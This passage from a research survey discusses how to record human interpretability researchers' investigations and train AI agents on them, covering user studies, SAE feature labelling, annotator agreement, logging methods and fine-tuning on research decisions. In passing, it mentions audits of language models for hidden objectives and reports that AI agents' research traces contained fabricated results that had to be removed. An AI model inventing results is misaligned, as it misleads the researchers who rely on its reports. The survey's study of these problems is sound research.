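*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment that tested a possible reason for this over-trust. The theory of bounded rationality holds that people have limited time and attention, so they often settle for an answer that seems good enough. A clear chart might encourage this by offering a plausible answer straight away.

The team divided 119 machine-learning practitioners into five groups and gave them the same census task, again with the altered ages. Two groups received charts from a GAM or SHAP, and two received interactive dashboards made by Microsoft and Google. The control group had no built-in explanation tool, so its members had to write code to get an explanation or open a hint for help. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions, such as which change to a person's details would reverse the model's prediction.

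The control group answered 59% of the questions correctly and took about 20 minutes. The groups with tools took three to five minutes and scored between 41% and 44%. This is barely above the 40% expected from random guessing, since two of the five options for each question counted as correct. The team had hoped that the interactive dashboards would encourage more careful thought, but the dashboards required more effort than the charts and did not improve accuracy.

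This suggests that people think harder about evidence they had to obtain themselves, but it doesn't show that explanations are harmful in themselves. The control group opened about twice as many hints as the groups with charts, and at least one hint contained a chart that the other groups saw from the start. Its members also wrote more of their own code and read more of the documentation.

The set-up used to record traces can change how analysts work. A polished dashboard makes each click easy to log, but analysts may work less carefully in it than in their own notebooks. A developer would then be training an agent on habits the dashboard encouraged.

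### What practitioners say they do

Interviews give a more favourable picture. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports interviews with 22 practitioners from 20 companies, averaging 52 minutes each. Most were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, in fields such as banking and healthcare. They described building test cases with known right answers and looking for unusual inputs on which a model might fail. One said that a model's most important inputs are usually obvious, and that the fifth or sixth is more likely to reveal something new.

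Some interviewees were also wary of their tools. One found that LIME, another method for explaining single predictions, gave very different results from one run to the next. He considered SHAP more consistent but not necessarily good enough. These doubts are compatible with the over-trust that Kaur and colleagues observed, because people can describe good practice in an interview and still accept a convenient chart when they have a question to answer. This is a reason to collect records of actual work as well as accounts of it.

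Hong and colleagues found that interpreting a model is often group work. "Model builders" create and test the model, "model breakers" use their knowledge of the subject to find faults in it, and "model consumers", such as doctors or loan officers, act on its output. One doctor described meetings every three weeks where people criticised the latest models, which the builders then worked to improve. A recording of a builder's screen would show the changes but not the criticism that led to them. Research on model internals involves fewer of these roles, but teams do much of it, and they also do some of their reasoning in conversation.

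*From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) reports on practitioners who work with language, which is closer to the subject here. The 18 participants, all from one large technology company, had different tasks but nearly the same difficulties with interpretability methods. In a follow-up with seven practitioners, the self-described experts still had much to learn, and the study calls them "perpetual intermediates". Anyone choosing people to record should therefore test their skill rather than rely on their own assessment of it.

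### Three specialists diagnose SAE features

The specialists in *DECODE* examined automatic explanations of the 16,384 SAE features in one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B. Three language models had each written an explanation of every feature. The specialists had to decide whether the explanations were right and, if not, what had gone wrong. They sorted features into five categories:

- **Well-explained:** the explanations match the texts that activate the feature.
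- **Missed syntax:** the explanations overlook a pattern in the wording, such as a shared prefix.
- **Missed context:** they overlook a shared topic or tone.
- **Noisy activation:** the feature responds to texts with nothing clear in common, so no explanation would fit.
- **Incoherent splitting:** two features divide one concept between them in an arbitrary way.

The specialists worked in three stages. They compared pairs of similar features to find arbitrary splits, then judged the explanations, then diagnosed the ones that seemed wrong. After each judgment, a classifier retrained on the labels so far and predicted the remaining ones. The specialists decided when its predictions were stable enough to apply to all the remaining features.

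The table compares each specialist's hand-made labels with the totals after the classifier spread them. Many hand-made labels were intermediate decisions, such as "needs revision", so the counts by category add up to less than the number of labels.

| | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience in interpretability | 1.5 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| Time spent | 127 minutes | 112 minutes | 132 minutes |
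| Labels made by hand | 138 | 167 | 168 |
| Well-explained, by hand → total | 41 → 8,403 | 40 → 7,567 | 61 → 7,319 |
| Noisy activation | 16 → 7,123 | 20 → 7,369 | 25 → 7,613 |
| Missed syntax | 3 → 70 | 6 → 1,187 | 4 → 820 |
| Missed context | 2 → 731 | 3 → 243 | 2 → 590 |
| Incoherent splitting | 26 → 57 | 16 → 18 | 14 → 42 |

All three specialists found that about half of the features were well-explained and that noise was the main problem with the rest. They differed most on missed syntax, where P2's total was 17 times P1's. But that difference is based on six hand-made labels from P2 and three from P1, so the classifier may have exaggerated a small difference between the specialists.

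Only 33 features received a final label from more than one specialist, which makes agreement hard to measure. DECODE measured it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two people agree on a share p of cases and would agree on a share c by chance, kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c), so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 perfect agreement. The three pairs of specialists scored between 0.48 and 0.66, which is moderate to substantial. The specialists differed mainly in how strictly they judged whether a feature was well-explained and not noisy.

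To judge the quality of the labels, one of DECODE's creators spent about eight hours labelling the 233 features that at least one specialist had diagnosed, with Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning as a second opinion. These reference labels are also one person's judgment and could be wrong. The team compared the other labels with them using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms and weights each category equally. The specialists' hand-made labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65, while the classifier's labels scored only 0.23 to 0.29.

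Combining all three specialists' labels gave a score of 0.62, compared with about 0.4 for each specialist's full set. DECODE recommends combining several experts for this reason, but the extra people mostly helped by inspecting more features, so that hand-made labels replaced more of the classifier's. Those replacements produced a net gain of 158 correct labels, while majority voting on the shared features added nine. The combined score is no better than what each specialist achieved on the features they had inspected.

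Still, the specialists caught faults that automatic scores missed. Simple rules based on those scores found only 10% of the noisy features in the reference set and labeled most of the other noisy features well-explained. Each specialist's full set of labels, including the classifier's, identified between 67% and 87% of the noisy features.

### Judgments without the steps behind them

DECODE's classifier learns from expert judgments, not from traces. In the last two stages, it receives the specialist's label for each feature and 11 numbers that summarise the explanation scores, the agreement among the explanations and the feature's activations. It learns which numbers tend to go with which label. It has no access to the order in which the specialist looked at the evidence, what they suspected, or why they changed their mind.

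The team observed details of the sessions that this leaves out. P2 usually read the automatic explanations before looking at the texts. For one feature, the explanations centred on the word "missing". P2 looked for that idea in the texts, found few matches and marked the explanation as wrong. P2 later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. This happened with three features. P1 and P3 formed their own idea from the texts first and did not have the problem. The final label for the "missing" feature was "well-explained", so nobody could learn from it that P2 had first rejected the explanation, or how to avoid that mistake.

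P1 found another fault by comparing two features. One responded to words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", and the other responded only to "state". Each had an accurate explanation, so only the comparison revealed the arbitrary split. An agent could learn to make that comparison from a trace, but it would learn only the conclusion from the label "incoherent splitting".

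Even a complete recording of these sessions would be a limited demonstration. The specialists spent about a minute on each item, worked from fixed examples, and could not ablate or steer anything. P3 wanted to type in new text to see whether a feature would respond, but the system did not allow it. P3 also took sudden jumps in the classifier's predictions as a cue to reconsider the latest label, so some of the recorded judgments would partly reflect the software.

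### How often specialists agree

Other SAE studies have found similar levels of agreement, again with few people. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers with SAE experience independently labelled the relationship between the input and output sides of each of 40 features as "equivalent", "shift" or "break". They agreed on 70% of the features, for a kappa of 0.58.

Agreement can be much worse when people give ratings. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), nine evaluators rated explanations of an image-generating network on qualities such as faithfulness and usefulness. Their ratings were within one point of each other 78% of the time but exactly the same only 32% of the time, and kappa was close to zero. The paper attributes the low agreement to differences in expertise that made some evaluators consistently stricter than others. If so, an agent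 rewarded based on one person's ratings would partly learn how strict that person is.

Many papers don't measure disagreement between analysts. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two authors together inspected 30 features from each SAE and decided whether each feature had a clear explanation. They acknowledge that the method depends heavily on subjective judgment. Because they worked together, nobody can tell how often they would have disagreed.

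Experts can also appear to agree because their answers are vague. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines 722 features that experts had labelled for an earlier project. The labels average three words, and only 235 are distinct. "Plural nouns" alone covers 101 features. On average, a label leaves 2.85 bits of uncertainty about which feature it describes, roughly equivalent to a choice among seven features. Two experts who both write "plural nouns" may therefore have noticed different things. A trace would preserve the examples and tests behind each label, so it would be more useful than the label for teaching and for comparing experts.

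Larger studies in other fields show that competent analysts can disagree about the main conclusion as well as the details. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) describes an experiment in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) cites a study in which 73 teams produced widely varying estimates for one question about immigration policy. The paper finds that AI analysts diverge too. Interpretability researchers also make analytic choices, such as which inputs to compare and what to substitute for an ablated component, so two experts' traces may differ in their conclusions as well as their steps.

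### The lack of observed investigations

None of these studies followed specialists through a full investigation of a model's internals. A think-aloud study, in which people say what they are thinking as they work, would be ideal, but a limited search in December 2026 found none with interpretability specialists.

Some newer user studies mostly recruited people who are not interpretability researchers. *ConceptViz* (2025), for example, presents a tool for exploring SAE features and tests it on 12 computer science students, three of whom had done research on explaining AI. The Bau Lab interviews, described in Northeastern University's *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (2025), cover interpretability researchers but do not include observing them at work.

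Audits for hidden behaviour would be a good place to start, because the right answer is known. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) involved human teams, and Sheshadri and colleagues took two of AuditBench's techniques from that paper. One has the target model write the user's next message, and the other has it continue plain text outside the chat format. But only agents investigated AuditBench's target models, so the benchmark has no human success rate to compare with theirs. Recording people on the same targets would provide a human baseline and traces with known answers. Each target would need people who had not already solved it.

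### Whom to record, and how many per problem

The best people to record are those who regularly investigate model internals and do it well. Years of experience and self-described expertise are weak guides to skill, so a collector could first test candidates on a short problem with a planted answer. This would also show whether they look for evidence against their own ideas. Recruiting from several research groups would help, because colleagues may share habits.

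The number of analysts needed per problem depends on how easy the answer is to miss. If each analyst independently notices something with probability q, the chance that at least one of n analysts notices it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Four of the 11 data scientists in the 2020 study questioned the jump at age 38, so q was about 0.36. At that rate, the chance that at least one analyst notices the jump is 74% with three analysts and 90% with five. Only one of the 11 noticed the duplicate employer names, and at that rate five analysts would have a 38% chance. Specialists should do better on their own problems, but nobody has measured by how much.

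The same figures show why a collector should not just keep the majority's answer. When only a third of analysts notice a fault, most groups of three will vote that nothing is wrong. Agreement between two analysts isn't proof either, because both would miss the jump 40% of the time. The minority's trace may be the most valuable one, and planted ground truth lets the collector identify it.

A reasonable plan would be to have two people work separately on each ordinary problem and bring in a third if they disagree. DECODE similarly suggests sending only uncertain cases to additional experts. Five or more analysts could work on each problem in a smaller set with planted ground truth, to show how many good routes lead to the same answer. Analysts should form their own conclusions before seeing anyone else's or an automatic explanation.

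The cost depends mostly on how long an investigation takes. DECODE's specialists earned $70 an hour. At that rate, having three people each spend two hours on each of 100 problems would cost $42,000, and 40 hours on each would cost $840,000. Many-analyst studies in other fields have taken far more time. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) estimates that one finance study with 164 teams took about 27 person-years in total, or two months per team. Because there are few specialists, a first collection would probably have to use problems that one person can finish in a day or less.

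## What to record during an investigation

Collectors need to settle the recording format before the first session, because specialists' time is expensive and missing information can rarely be recovered. A log of code and results takes little effort to keep but leaves out the reasons for each step. Reasons are harder to capture because investigators have to stop and state them, and they tend to give a tidier account if they wait until later.

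The table compares the main ways to build a collection. A collector should also check who did the work in each case, because many data sets of "research traces" contain no human research.

| Method | Who did the work | Main cost | Coverage | Typical distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live log of tool calls and notebook cells | A person, often with an AI assistant | Software, then very little | Every run, including failures | No reasons, and no thinking done off screen |
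| Reasons spoken or written during the work | A person | Slower work and transcription | Hypotheses and doubts | Silent stretches, and more careful work than usual |
| Reconstruction from papers and old code | A person, though a model usually writes the entries | Computing | Whatever the researchers saved | Missing failures and tidied reasons |
| Synthetic traces written backwards from papers | A language model | Computing | Any published topic | Too direct, with few failures |
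| Logs of AI agents' own research | An AI agent | Computing | Every step, with real results | The agent's habits, including invented results |

### Logging the work as it happens

Many interpretability researchers work in notebooks, where they run code one cell at a time. *Observing Fine-Grained Changes in Jupyter Notebooks During Development Time* (Titov, Grotov and colleagues, 2025) introduces a plugin that saves a cell's code each time someone runs it, along with the time and any error. Eleven students and nine professionals used it for data analysis and machine-learning tasks, producing more than 100 hours of logs and 9,207 cell executions. A second tool replays a log to restore the notebook to any earlier state.

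Such a log includes work that version control misses, because programmers choose when to commit. An earlier study that Titov and colleagues cite found that 37% of code changes never reached version control.

However, the reasons for a change are hard to infer from the code. The team labelled 400 changes by purpose, such as fixing a syntax error or exploring a variable, and asked GPT-4o to do the same. Its labels overlapped with the team's final labels in only 55% of cases. A newer model would probably do better, but some changes are ambiguous to any reader. For example, an interpretability researcher who repeats an ablation with a different baseline may be correcting a mistake or looking for a nicer result.

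Most of a notebook log is also routine. GPT-4o labeled 72% of the purposes as fixing, editing or tidying code, and 14% as exploration. An agent trained on unfiltered logs would mostly learn to debug, which is a poor use of specialists' time.

Researchers who work through a coding agent already leave a written log in the conversation. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads each session when it ends and sorts the events into types, including decisions, experiments, dead ends and changes of direction. An entry for a dead end gives the hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson. The tool also labels each event as the user's own, suggested by the AI, carried out by the AI, or revised by the user. An AI suggestion keeps that label until the user explicitly confirms it. Without such labels, a trace presented as an expert's could consist largely of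 a model's decisions.

Automatic summaries make mistakes, so a collector should keep the raw session too. In *Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model draws a graph of another agent's research steps. Experts who checked seven cases judged 98% of the steps and 96% of the links between them correct. But the model sometimes attached a new branch to the end of the previous one, which made independent lines of work look as if one had led to the next.

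### Capturing the reasons

The most direct way to record people's reasons is to have them think aloud. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, asked 640 people to think aloud while combining four numbers to make 24. Coding the 4,947 usable recordings by hand would have taken an estimated 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it in under two hours for $74, although it agreed with the human coders less than they agreed with each other.

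Missing commentary was a bigger problem than cost. The team discarded 1,240 of 6,400 recordings because they contained no relevant speech, even though software reminded people to talk when they fell silent. Interpretability sessions include long stretches of reading code and waiting for results, so they could have more gaps in commentary.

Thinking aloud can also affect the work. People who thought aloud took an average of 125 seconds per problem, compared with 118 for those who worked silently. They solved 49% of the problems and the silent group solved 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* describes a meta-analysis of 94 studies, which found that performance did not change when people only voiced their thoughts but improved when they had to explain them. Entering a rival hypothesis on a form requires an explanation, so it would probably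 make researchers more careful than usual. The extra care is good for demonstrations, but it makes the traces a misleading baseline for researchers' normal performance.

Asking for reasons afterwards interferes less with the work but gives less reliable answers. *Cognitive processes of scientific problem-solving while using simulations*, a comparison of experts and novices, used live reports because people may add, remove or alter steps when they recall them.

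A short note before each experiment is a reasonable compromise. The AI agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) must save its plans to version control before running the experiments that use them, and mark which claims are exploratory. The same rule would work for people, since the timestamp shows that a prediction came before the result.

Interpretability has at least one public example of live reasoning. In *Real-Time Research Recording*, Nanda filmed himself trying to find out what happens in a toy transformer without positional embeddings, the signals that tell a model where each token is. A viewer suggested in a comment on the forum post that spikes in the training loss came from a "max" in the code that should have been a "min". A finished paper would probably have left out both the bug and the confusion it caused.

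### Rebuilding traces from old files

Old papers and code are plentiful, but they contain only what researchers chose to save. The ResearchTrails data set in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, for example, relies on version-control histories, so it misses any experiment that nobody saved there.

Liu and colleagues measured how much information about failed attempts a conventional write-up loses. They compared two sets of records from seven machine-learning tasks that AI agents had attempted many times. One set included the agents' failed attempts, while the other had only a paper-style account of the official solution and its code. A language model answered 35 questions about dead ends and lessons, and scored 81% with the fuller records and 16% with the write-ups. A lower score was expected because the write-ups left out the failed attempts, but the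 result shows how little of that information a reader can infer.

The team then gave new agents one of the two kinds of record on five of the tasks. The agents with the failure records found a useful first step sooner on all five, but finished behind on two. On one of those two, the agent with the failure records kept to a design recommended in the records, while the other agent found a better design that wasn't in them. An entry for a dead end should therefore give the conditions in which the idea failed, so a later reader can judge whether the lesson still applies.

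### Synthetic traces written backwards

When a paper is the only record of an investigation, a language model can write a plausible account of how someone might have arrived at the paper's ideas. *IdeaTrail* (Guo, 2026) presents 1,170 traces made this way. People selected the source papers and proposals, but language models wrote every step. Each trace starts with a broad question and ends with a research idea or a full proposal. The traces contain literature searches, notes and rejected ideas but no experiments, so they cover only the start of an investigation.

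The main difficulty is hindsight. A model given the answer tends to write early steps that already point to it. Guo therefore divides the work between two roles. The "Advisor" receives the final proposal and lists the terms and conclusions that must not appear before a given stage. The "Generator" receives only the question, its tools and its own work so far, and writes the next step. The Advisor checks that step and sends it back if, for example, the Generator searches for the exact title of a paper it hasn't found yet. The search tools also exclude anything published after a set date.

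These checks reduce hindsight, but the Advisor still steers the trace towards a known ending. Guo acknowledges that the traces may be more coherent than real research and include too few failures. Generating and checking traces is also expensive, and Guo hasn't tested whether training on them improves an agent.

Research on students suggests how synthetic reasons might differ from real ones. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) had GPT-4.1 continue the spoken thoughts of ten students working on chemistry problems, and compared the results with 630 real utterances. The model's versions were longer and followed more smoothly from what came before, especially when it had more context. After a student said only "Two atoms", the model wrote out a multi-step solution. It also overestimated how often students would get the next step right.

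Experts think aloud more coherently than novices, so the gap may be smaller for interpretability researchers. But a model that edits out hesitation could easily remove the moment when a researcher becomes suspicious of a result.

### Traces from AI agents

Scientist World, from *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026), records research that actually took place, all of it done by AI agents. One group of agents turned 1,000 published AI papers into runnable tasks, and other agents tried to beat the score of each paper's method. An average attempt took 5.4 hours and included 25 experiments and 3.7 revisions of the idea. The collection covers about 6,400 hours. Because it includes the output and score of each experiment, a reader can check whether a decision led to a better result, which is impossible with IdeaTrail.

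Lu and colleagues also trained the small model Qwen3-8B to propose research ideas, first with SFT on 1,000 examples from the traces and then with RL on 1,500 ideas whose results they measured. A stronger model carried out Qwen3-8B's ideas on ten new papers. On a scale where 0 means matching the paper's method and 100 is roughly the level of frontier models, the median score rose from 41 before training to 84 after SFT and 106 after RL.

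Human traces may therefore be unnecessary for tasks with a reliable score, but interpretability tasks rarely have one. The team also had to remove fabricated results from the SFT examples, which is only possible if someone can compare a reported number with the raw output.

### Linking each number to its source

People also lose the link between a number and its source. Penkov and Shen (2026), in *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, audited seven months of records at a materials laboratory. Six studies recorded by hand contained 26 measured values. Thirteen matched what software extracted from the attached files, four differed, and nine had no counterpart in the extracted data. Someone had entered one hardness value as 14.1 gigapascals, but the software now read 8.97 from the file. A reader could not tell from the notebook alone whether the file, the software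 or the choice of measurement points had changed.

The agents cited their source files consistently, but only in free text, where software cannot easily check the citations. The redesigned notebook stores each extracted number with its source file, the name and version of the software that read the file, and any selection the analyst made. In one later study, selecting different measurement areas gave heights from 230 to 770 nanometres. An automatic check extracts each number again and flags any change. All 46 values that AI agents recorded in two trial studies passed this check.

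A patching or ablation score depends on similar choices, so its record should identify the target model, prompts, component, token positions, replacement activity, metric and code version. Nobody could have discovered from the scores alone that Wang and colleagues had first averaged over the wrong sentences. When a number is corrected, the trace should also keep the old one, because the mistake is part of the evidence. Penkov and Shen's notebook overwrites the old number.

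### A minimal record

Software can log the experiment and its raw result, but the researcher has to fill in the other fields, ideally in a sentence or less each. The example below, including its numbers, is invented. It concerns an attention head that might copy names, like the Name Movers in the IOI circuit, or might copy any word it attends to.

| Field | Who fills it in, and when | Invented example |
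|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Researcher, before the run | This head copies names (confidence 0.6) |
| Rival hypothesis | Researcher, before the run | This head copies any word (0.4) |
| Prediction under each | Researcher, before the run | The head will fail to copy ordinary nouns: probability 0.9 if it copies only names, 0.3 if it copies any word |
| Experiment | Software, during the run | Pass 200 ordinary nouns through the head's output weights, with settings and code version |
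| Raw result | Software, during the run | The same noun is among the top five predictions for 6 of the 200, with a link to the output file |
| Change in confidence | Researcher, after the run | From 0.6 to 0.82 |
| Next step | Researcher, after the run | Ablate the head on sentences with names |
| Reason for stopping | Researcher, when a line of work ends | No time left to test other kinds of word |

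Bayes' rule gives the new confidence. Let p be the confidence before the experiment, a the probability of the result under the hypothesis, and b its probability under the rival. If one of the two must be true, the new confidence is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). Here that is (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.54 / 0.66, or about 0.82.

Suppose the researcher had tested names instead, and the head copied them. That result also has a probability of 0.9 under the hypothesis. But a head that copies any word would copy names too, so the result has a probability of 0.85 under the rival hypothesis. The new confidence would be 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.34), or about 0.61, so the researcher would have learned almost nothing.

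Without the rival's prediction, the two entries would look equally convincing, because in both the researcher gave the result a 90% chance and it occurred. An agent trained on them could learn that either test is good enough. HyVE's test on the spam detector had the same flaw as the test with names.

The predictions also show, before anyone runs a test, how informative it could be. The opposite result would have lowered confidence to 0.18 in the test with ordinary nouns, but only to 0.50 in the test with names. A process evaluation could use this difference to credit a well-designed experiment even when the result is disappointing.

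These probabilities are rough guesses. Both hypotheses may be wrong, so the form should let the researcher assign some probability to "something else". Software could also calculate the confidence that the predictions imply and compare it with the researcher's own figure. A large gap would suggest a mistake in the reasoning or a reason the researcher hasn't written down.

### Consent, ownership and confidential models

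Titov and colleagues' plugin asks for consent before it sends any data to a server, but once running, it logs every notebook that the same Jupyter application can open, which could include a confidential project. A collector of interpretability traces should limit logging to one project folder, let participants pause logging, and let them review the trace before they submit it. Any cut should be marked in the trace, because a reader may otherwise mistake the gap for a sudden insight.

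Participants should also know how the collector will use their traces. *Metacognitive Steering* (2026) describes a proprietary data set of scientists' decisions during AI research sessions, including their notes, the links they clicked and how long they spent on each response. Someone may agree to researchers studying this behaviour but not to a company training a product on it, so the consent form should ask about the two uses separately. It should also set a deadline for withdrawal, because removing a trace's influence from a trained model is difficult.

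A researcher may not have the right to license everything in a trace. An employer may own the code and notes, and an AI assistant's terms of use may restrict training other models on its replies. Using open-weight target models and openly licensed code avoids some of these problems, but a collection limited to them would leave out companies' unreleased models, including those examined in some of the forensic investigations Lindsey describes.

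*TRACE* (Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite, 2026), a set of principles for AI-assisted research, warns that research records may contain personal information, unpublished ideas or restricted data. It recommends disclosure procedures and records whose level of detail a team can adjust. For a confidential model, a company could keep the full trace private and release only the hypotheses, predictions and decisions. An agent could still learn how to choose tests from the released version, but outsiders couldn't check the results.

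Being watched also affects what people are willing to record. Nanda says he chose a small toy question because it would make a good example, and he wouldn't have published the recording if it had been too much of a mess. Participants in the notebook study knew their solutions would appear on a public leaderboard. To reduce this pressure, a collector could pay for time rather than results and commit in advance to keeping every session from a fixed period. With participants' consent, the collector could log some of those sessions silently, without asking for reasons, to show how much asking changes the work.

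## Training a model to choose the next experiment

The simplest way to train on traces is to show a model the start of an investigation and have it predict the researcher's next decision. The closest test of this idea is Gong and colleagues' work on ResearchTrails in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*.

### From commits to decisions

Programmers save their work in commits, which record what changed in each file. Gong's team took papers from the 2022 to 2025 editions of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and had GPT-5.6 Sol read the commits behind each paper in order.

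GPT-5.6 Sol labels each commit as irrelevant to the research, starting a new decision, or supporting or revising an earlier one. A commit can also contain several decisions, or be left unclassified until later commits make its purpose clear. Commits that carry out the same scientific choice count as one decision, and so does a sweep over many values of one setting. GPT-5.6 Sol must quote the changed code as evidence, and software checks each quotation against the repository.

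Each decision has one of three categories: method, experiment or ablation. "Ablation" has a broader meaning here than in interpretability, since it includes any change to the settings of the authors' own method. Each decision also has an outcome, which shows whether the authors kept, replaced or abandoned it.

The 599 projects yielded 13,271 decisions, or about 22 each. More than half of the commits contained no research decision. The researchers kept 76.3% of their decisions and dropped or replaced the other 3,100 or so, which a paper would usually omit. In one project, on adjusting a trained network by changing the smoothness of its activation functions, the researchers introduced a function on 6 September 2024, replaced it four days later and replaced it again in November.

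However, a model trained on these histories learns which experiments came earlier but not their results. The extraction removes notebook outputs and keeps only basic details of logs and result files, such as their size. GPT-5.6 Sol is also instructed not to invent motives. The missing results are a serious gap because the next experiment in interpretability usually depends on the last result. For example, Wang and colleagues had reason to look for backup heads in the IOI circuit because removing the Name Movers had so little effect, and their search would look arbitrary without that result.

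The ResearchTrails paper doesn't break its 599 projects down by topic, so we don't know how many are about interpretability. Some probably are, since NeurIPS publishes interpretability research. But the paper describes only two projects at length, the activation-function project and one that merges tokens to make transformers faster, and neither is an attempt to explain a model.

### The similarity score

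A judge model compares each predicted decision with the one the researchers actually made. It gives 0 to 2 points for the component, meaning the part of the project the decision acts on, and 0 to 2 for the operation, such as adding, replacing or comparing something. The sum is a score from 0 to 4. These examples come from the judge's instructions:

| Actual decision | Prediction | Component | Operation | Score |
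|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the optimizer with AdamW | Replace the optimizer | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Replace the optimizer with AdamW | Compare AdamW with the current optimizer first | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Increase the batch size to 128 | Decrease the batch size to 32 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Replace the optimizer with AdamW | Replace the tokenizer with BPE | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The judge also rates specifics, such as the data set or the exact value, but the team leaves this rating out of the total. It considers batch sizes of 16 and 32 to be the same strategic decision. That is reasonable for batch sizes but would work badly for interpretability. Patching a head in layer 2 would probably count as a full match for patching one in layer 9, even though choosing the right head is much of the skill.

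To test the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, the team had Claude Opus 5 write paraphrases of real decisions, decisions that were only related to them, and unrelated ones. The judge gave the paraphrases an average score of 4.00, the related decisions 2.39 and the unrelated ones 0.10. All the average scores in the experiments below are under 2, so a typical prediction was further from the human decision than a related decision was.

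### Examples, skills and two controls

The first experiment involved no training. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, predicted a project's next decision from its first one, two or three. The team chose these early stages because they are the hardest to predict; scores level off once a model is given about three to five decisions. The team took examples from 19 projects and tested the predictions on 134 others.

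Some versions of the prompt included whole histories from the 19 projects. Others included "skills", written advice that Opus 5 distilled from the histories or from the final papers. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the predictions, and Opus 5 judged them again as a check.

| Added to the prompt | After 1 decision | After 2 | After 3 | Average | Average with Opus 5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.45 | 1.33 | 1.55 |
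| All 19 histories | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.37 | 1.34 | 1.57 |
| Two random histories | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.27 | 1.24 | 1.47 |
| The two most relevant histories | 1.36 | 1.46 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.66 |
| Skills from the histories | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.61 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Skills from shuffled histories | 1.36 | 1.31 | 1.39 | 1.35 | 1.59 |
| Skills from final papers | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.27 | 1.33 | 1.57 |

Relevant examples helped, but random ones gave slightly worse results than no examples. An agent with a library of interpretability traces would therefore need a good way to find the relevant ones.

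The shuffled histories contain the same decisions as the real ones, but in random order within each project. Skills distilled from them were barely better than plain prompting, so nearly all the benefit came from the order of the decisions. Skills distilled from the final papers improved Gemini's predictions when it had seen one decision but made them worse after two or three, so the papers were a poor substitute for the real histories. Both results are reasons to record investigations as they happen.

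The content of the skills makes the result less impressive, though. One rule is that a project with data but no measure of success will probably define a measure next. Another is to predict a small change to whatever the researchers worked on last when no other rule clearly applies. A third is to avoid naming exact values or particular models. These rules describe the usual order of steps in a machine-learning project, and they suit a score that ignores specifics. Nobody could learn that order from shuffled histories, so the shuffled control was likely to do badly whether or not the original order reflected good judgment.

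Other patterns in the histories are closer to what an investigator needs. One is to build a small problem that isolates the cause when several mechanisms could explain a result. Another is to try a different probe to find out whether the fault lies in a representation or in how researchers measured it. In two simulated conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol first suggested a remedy for the user's problem, but with the skills it suggested finding out which component needed repair. An interpretability team would want this kind of change, but two examples only illustrate it.

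### Fine-tuning on human decisions

The team then trained Qwen3-8B on the openings of 125 projects, starting with SFT. The training minimises this loss:

L(θ) = −E[ Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | p, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) ]

Here aₜ is the text of the researchers' t-th decision, and p is the instruction. π_θ(aₜ | …) is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to that text given the instruction and all the earlier decisions. The sum covers the decisions in one project, and E is the average over projects. A decision consists of many tokens, so its log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. A token to which the model assigned a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 5% adds 3.00.

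SFT raised the similarity score from 1.03 to 1.20 by the third pass through the data. The score then stopped improving, even though the probability the model assigned to human decisions it had not seen in training kept rising.

The paper doesn't explain this, but the two measures test different things. Likelihood depends on every token of the human's text, including its wording and the specifics that the similarity score leaves out. The similarity score depends only on the answer the model gives when it picks the most likely token at each step. Suppose the model gives the human's decision a probability of 5% and a worse one 40%. If further training changes these to 15% and 30%, the likelihood triples, but the model still answers with the worse decision.

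### Reinforcement learning with groups of answers

To improve the answers directly, the team continued with RL. It used a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that compares several answers to the same question. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The model reads the opening decisions of a project and writes eight predictions of the next one.
2. GPT-5.6 Sol gives each prediction a similarity score, which serves as its reward. A prediction in the wrong format gets 0.
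3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward to get the prediction's "advantage". If the rewards are 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 1.5, so the best prediction has an advantage of 2.5 and the worst −1.5. If all eight rewards are equal, the program skips the group, because it contains no information about which answer is better.
4. The program adjusts the weights to make predictions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

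A penalty keeps the model from changing too much after SFT. For each token, it equals β(r − log r − 1), where r is the token's probability under the SFT model divided by its probability under the current model. The penalty is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. The team set the penalty's strength, β, to 0.04.

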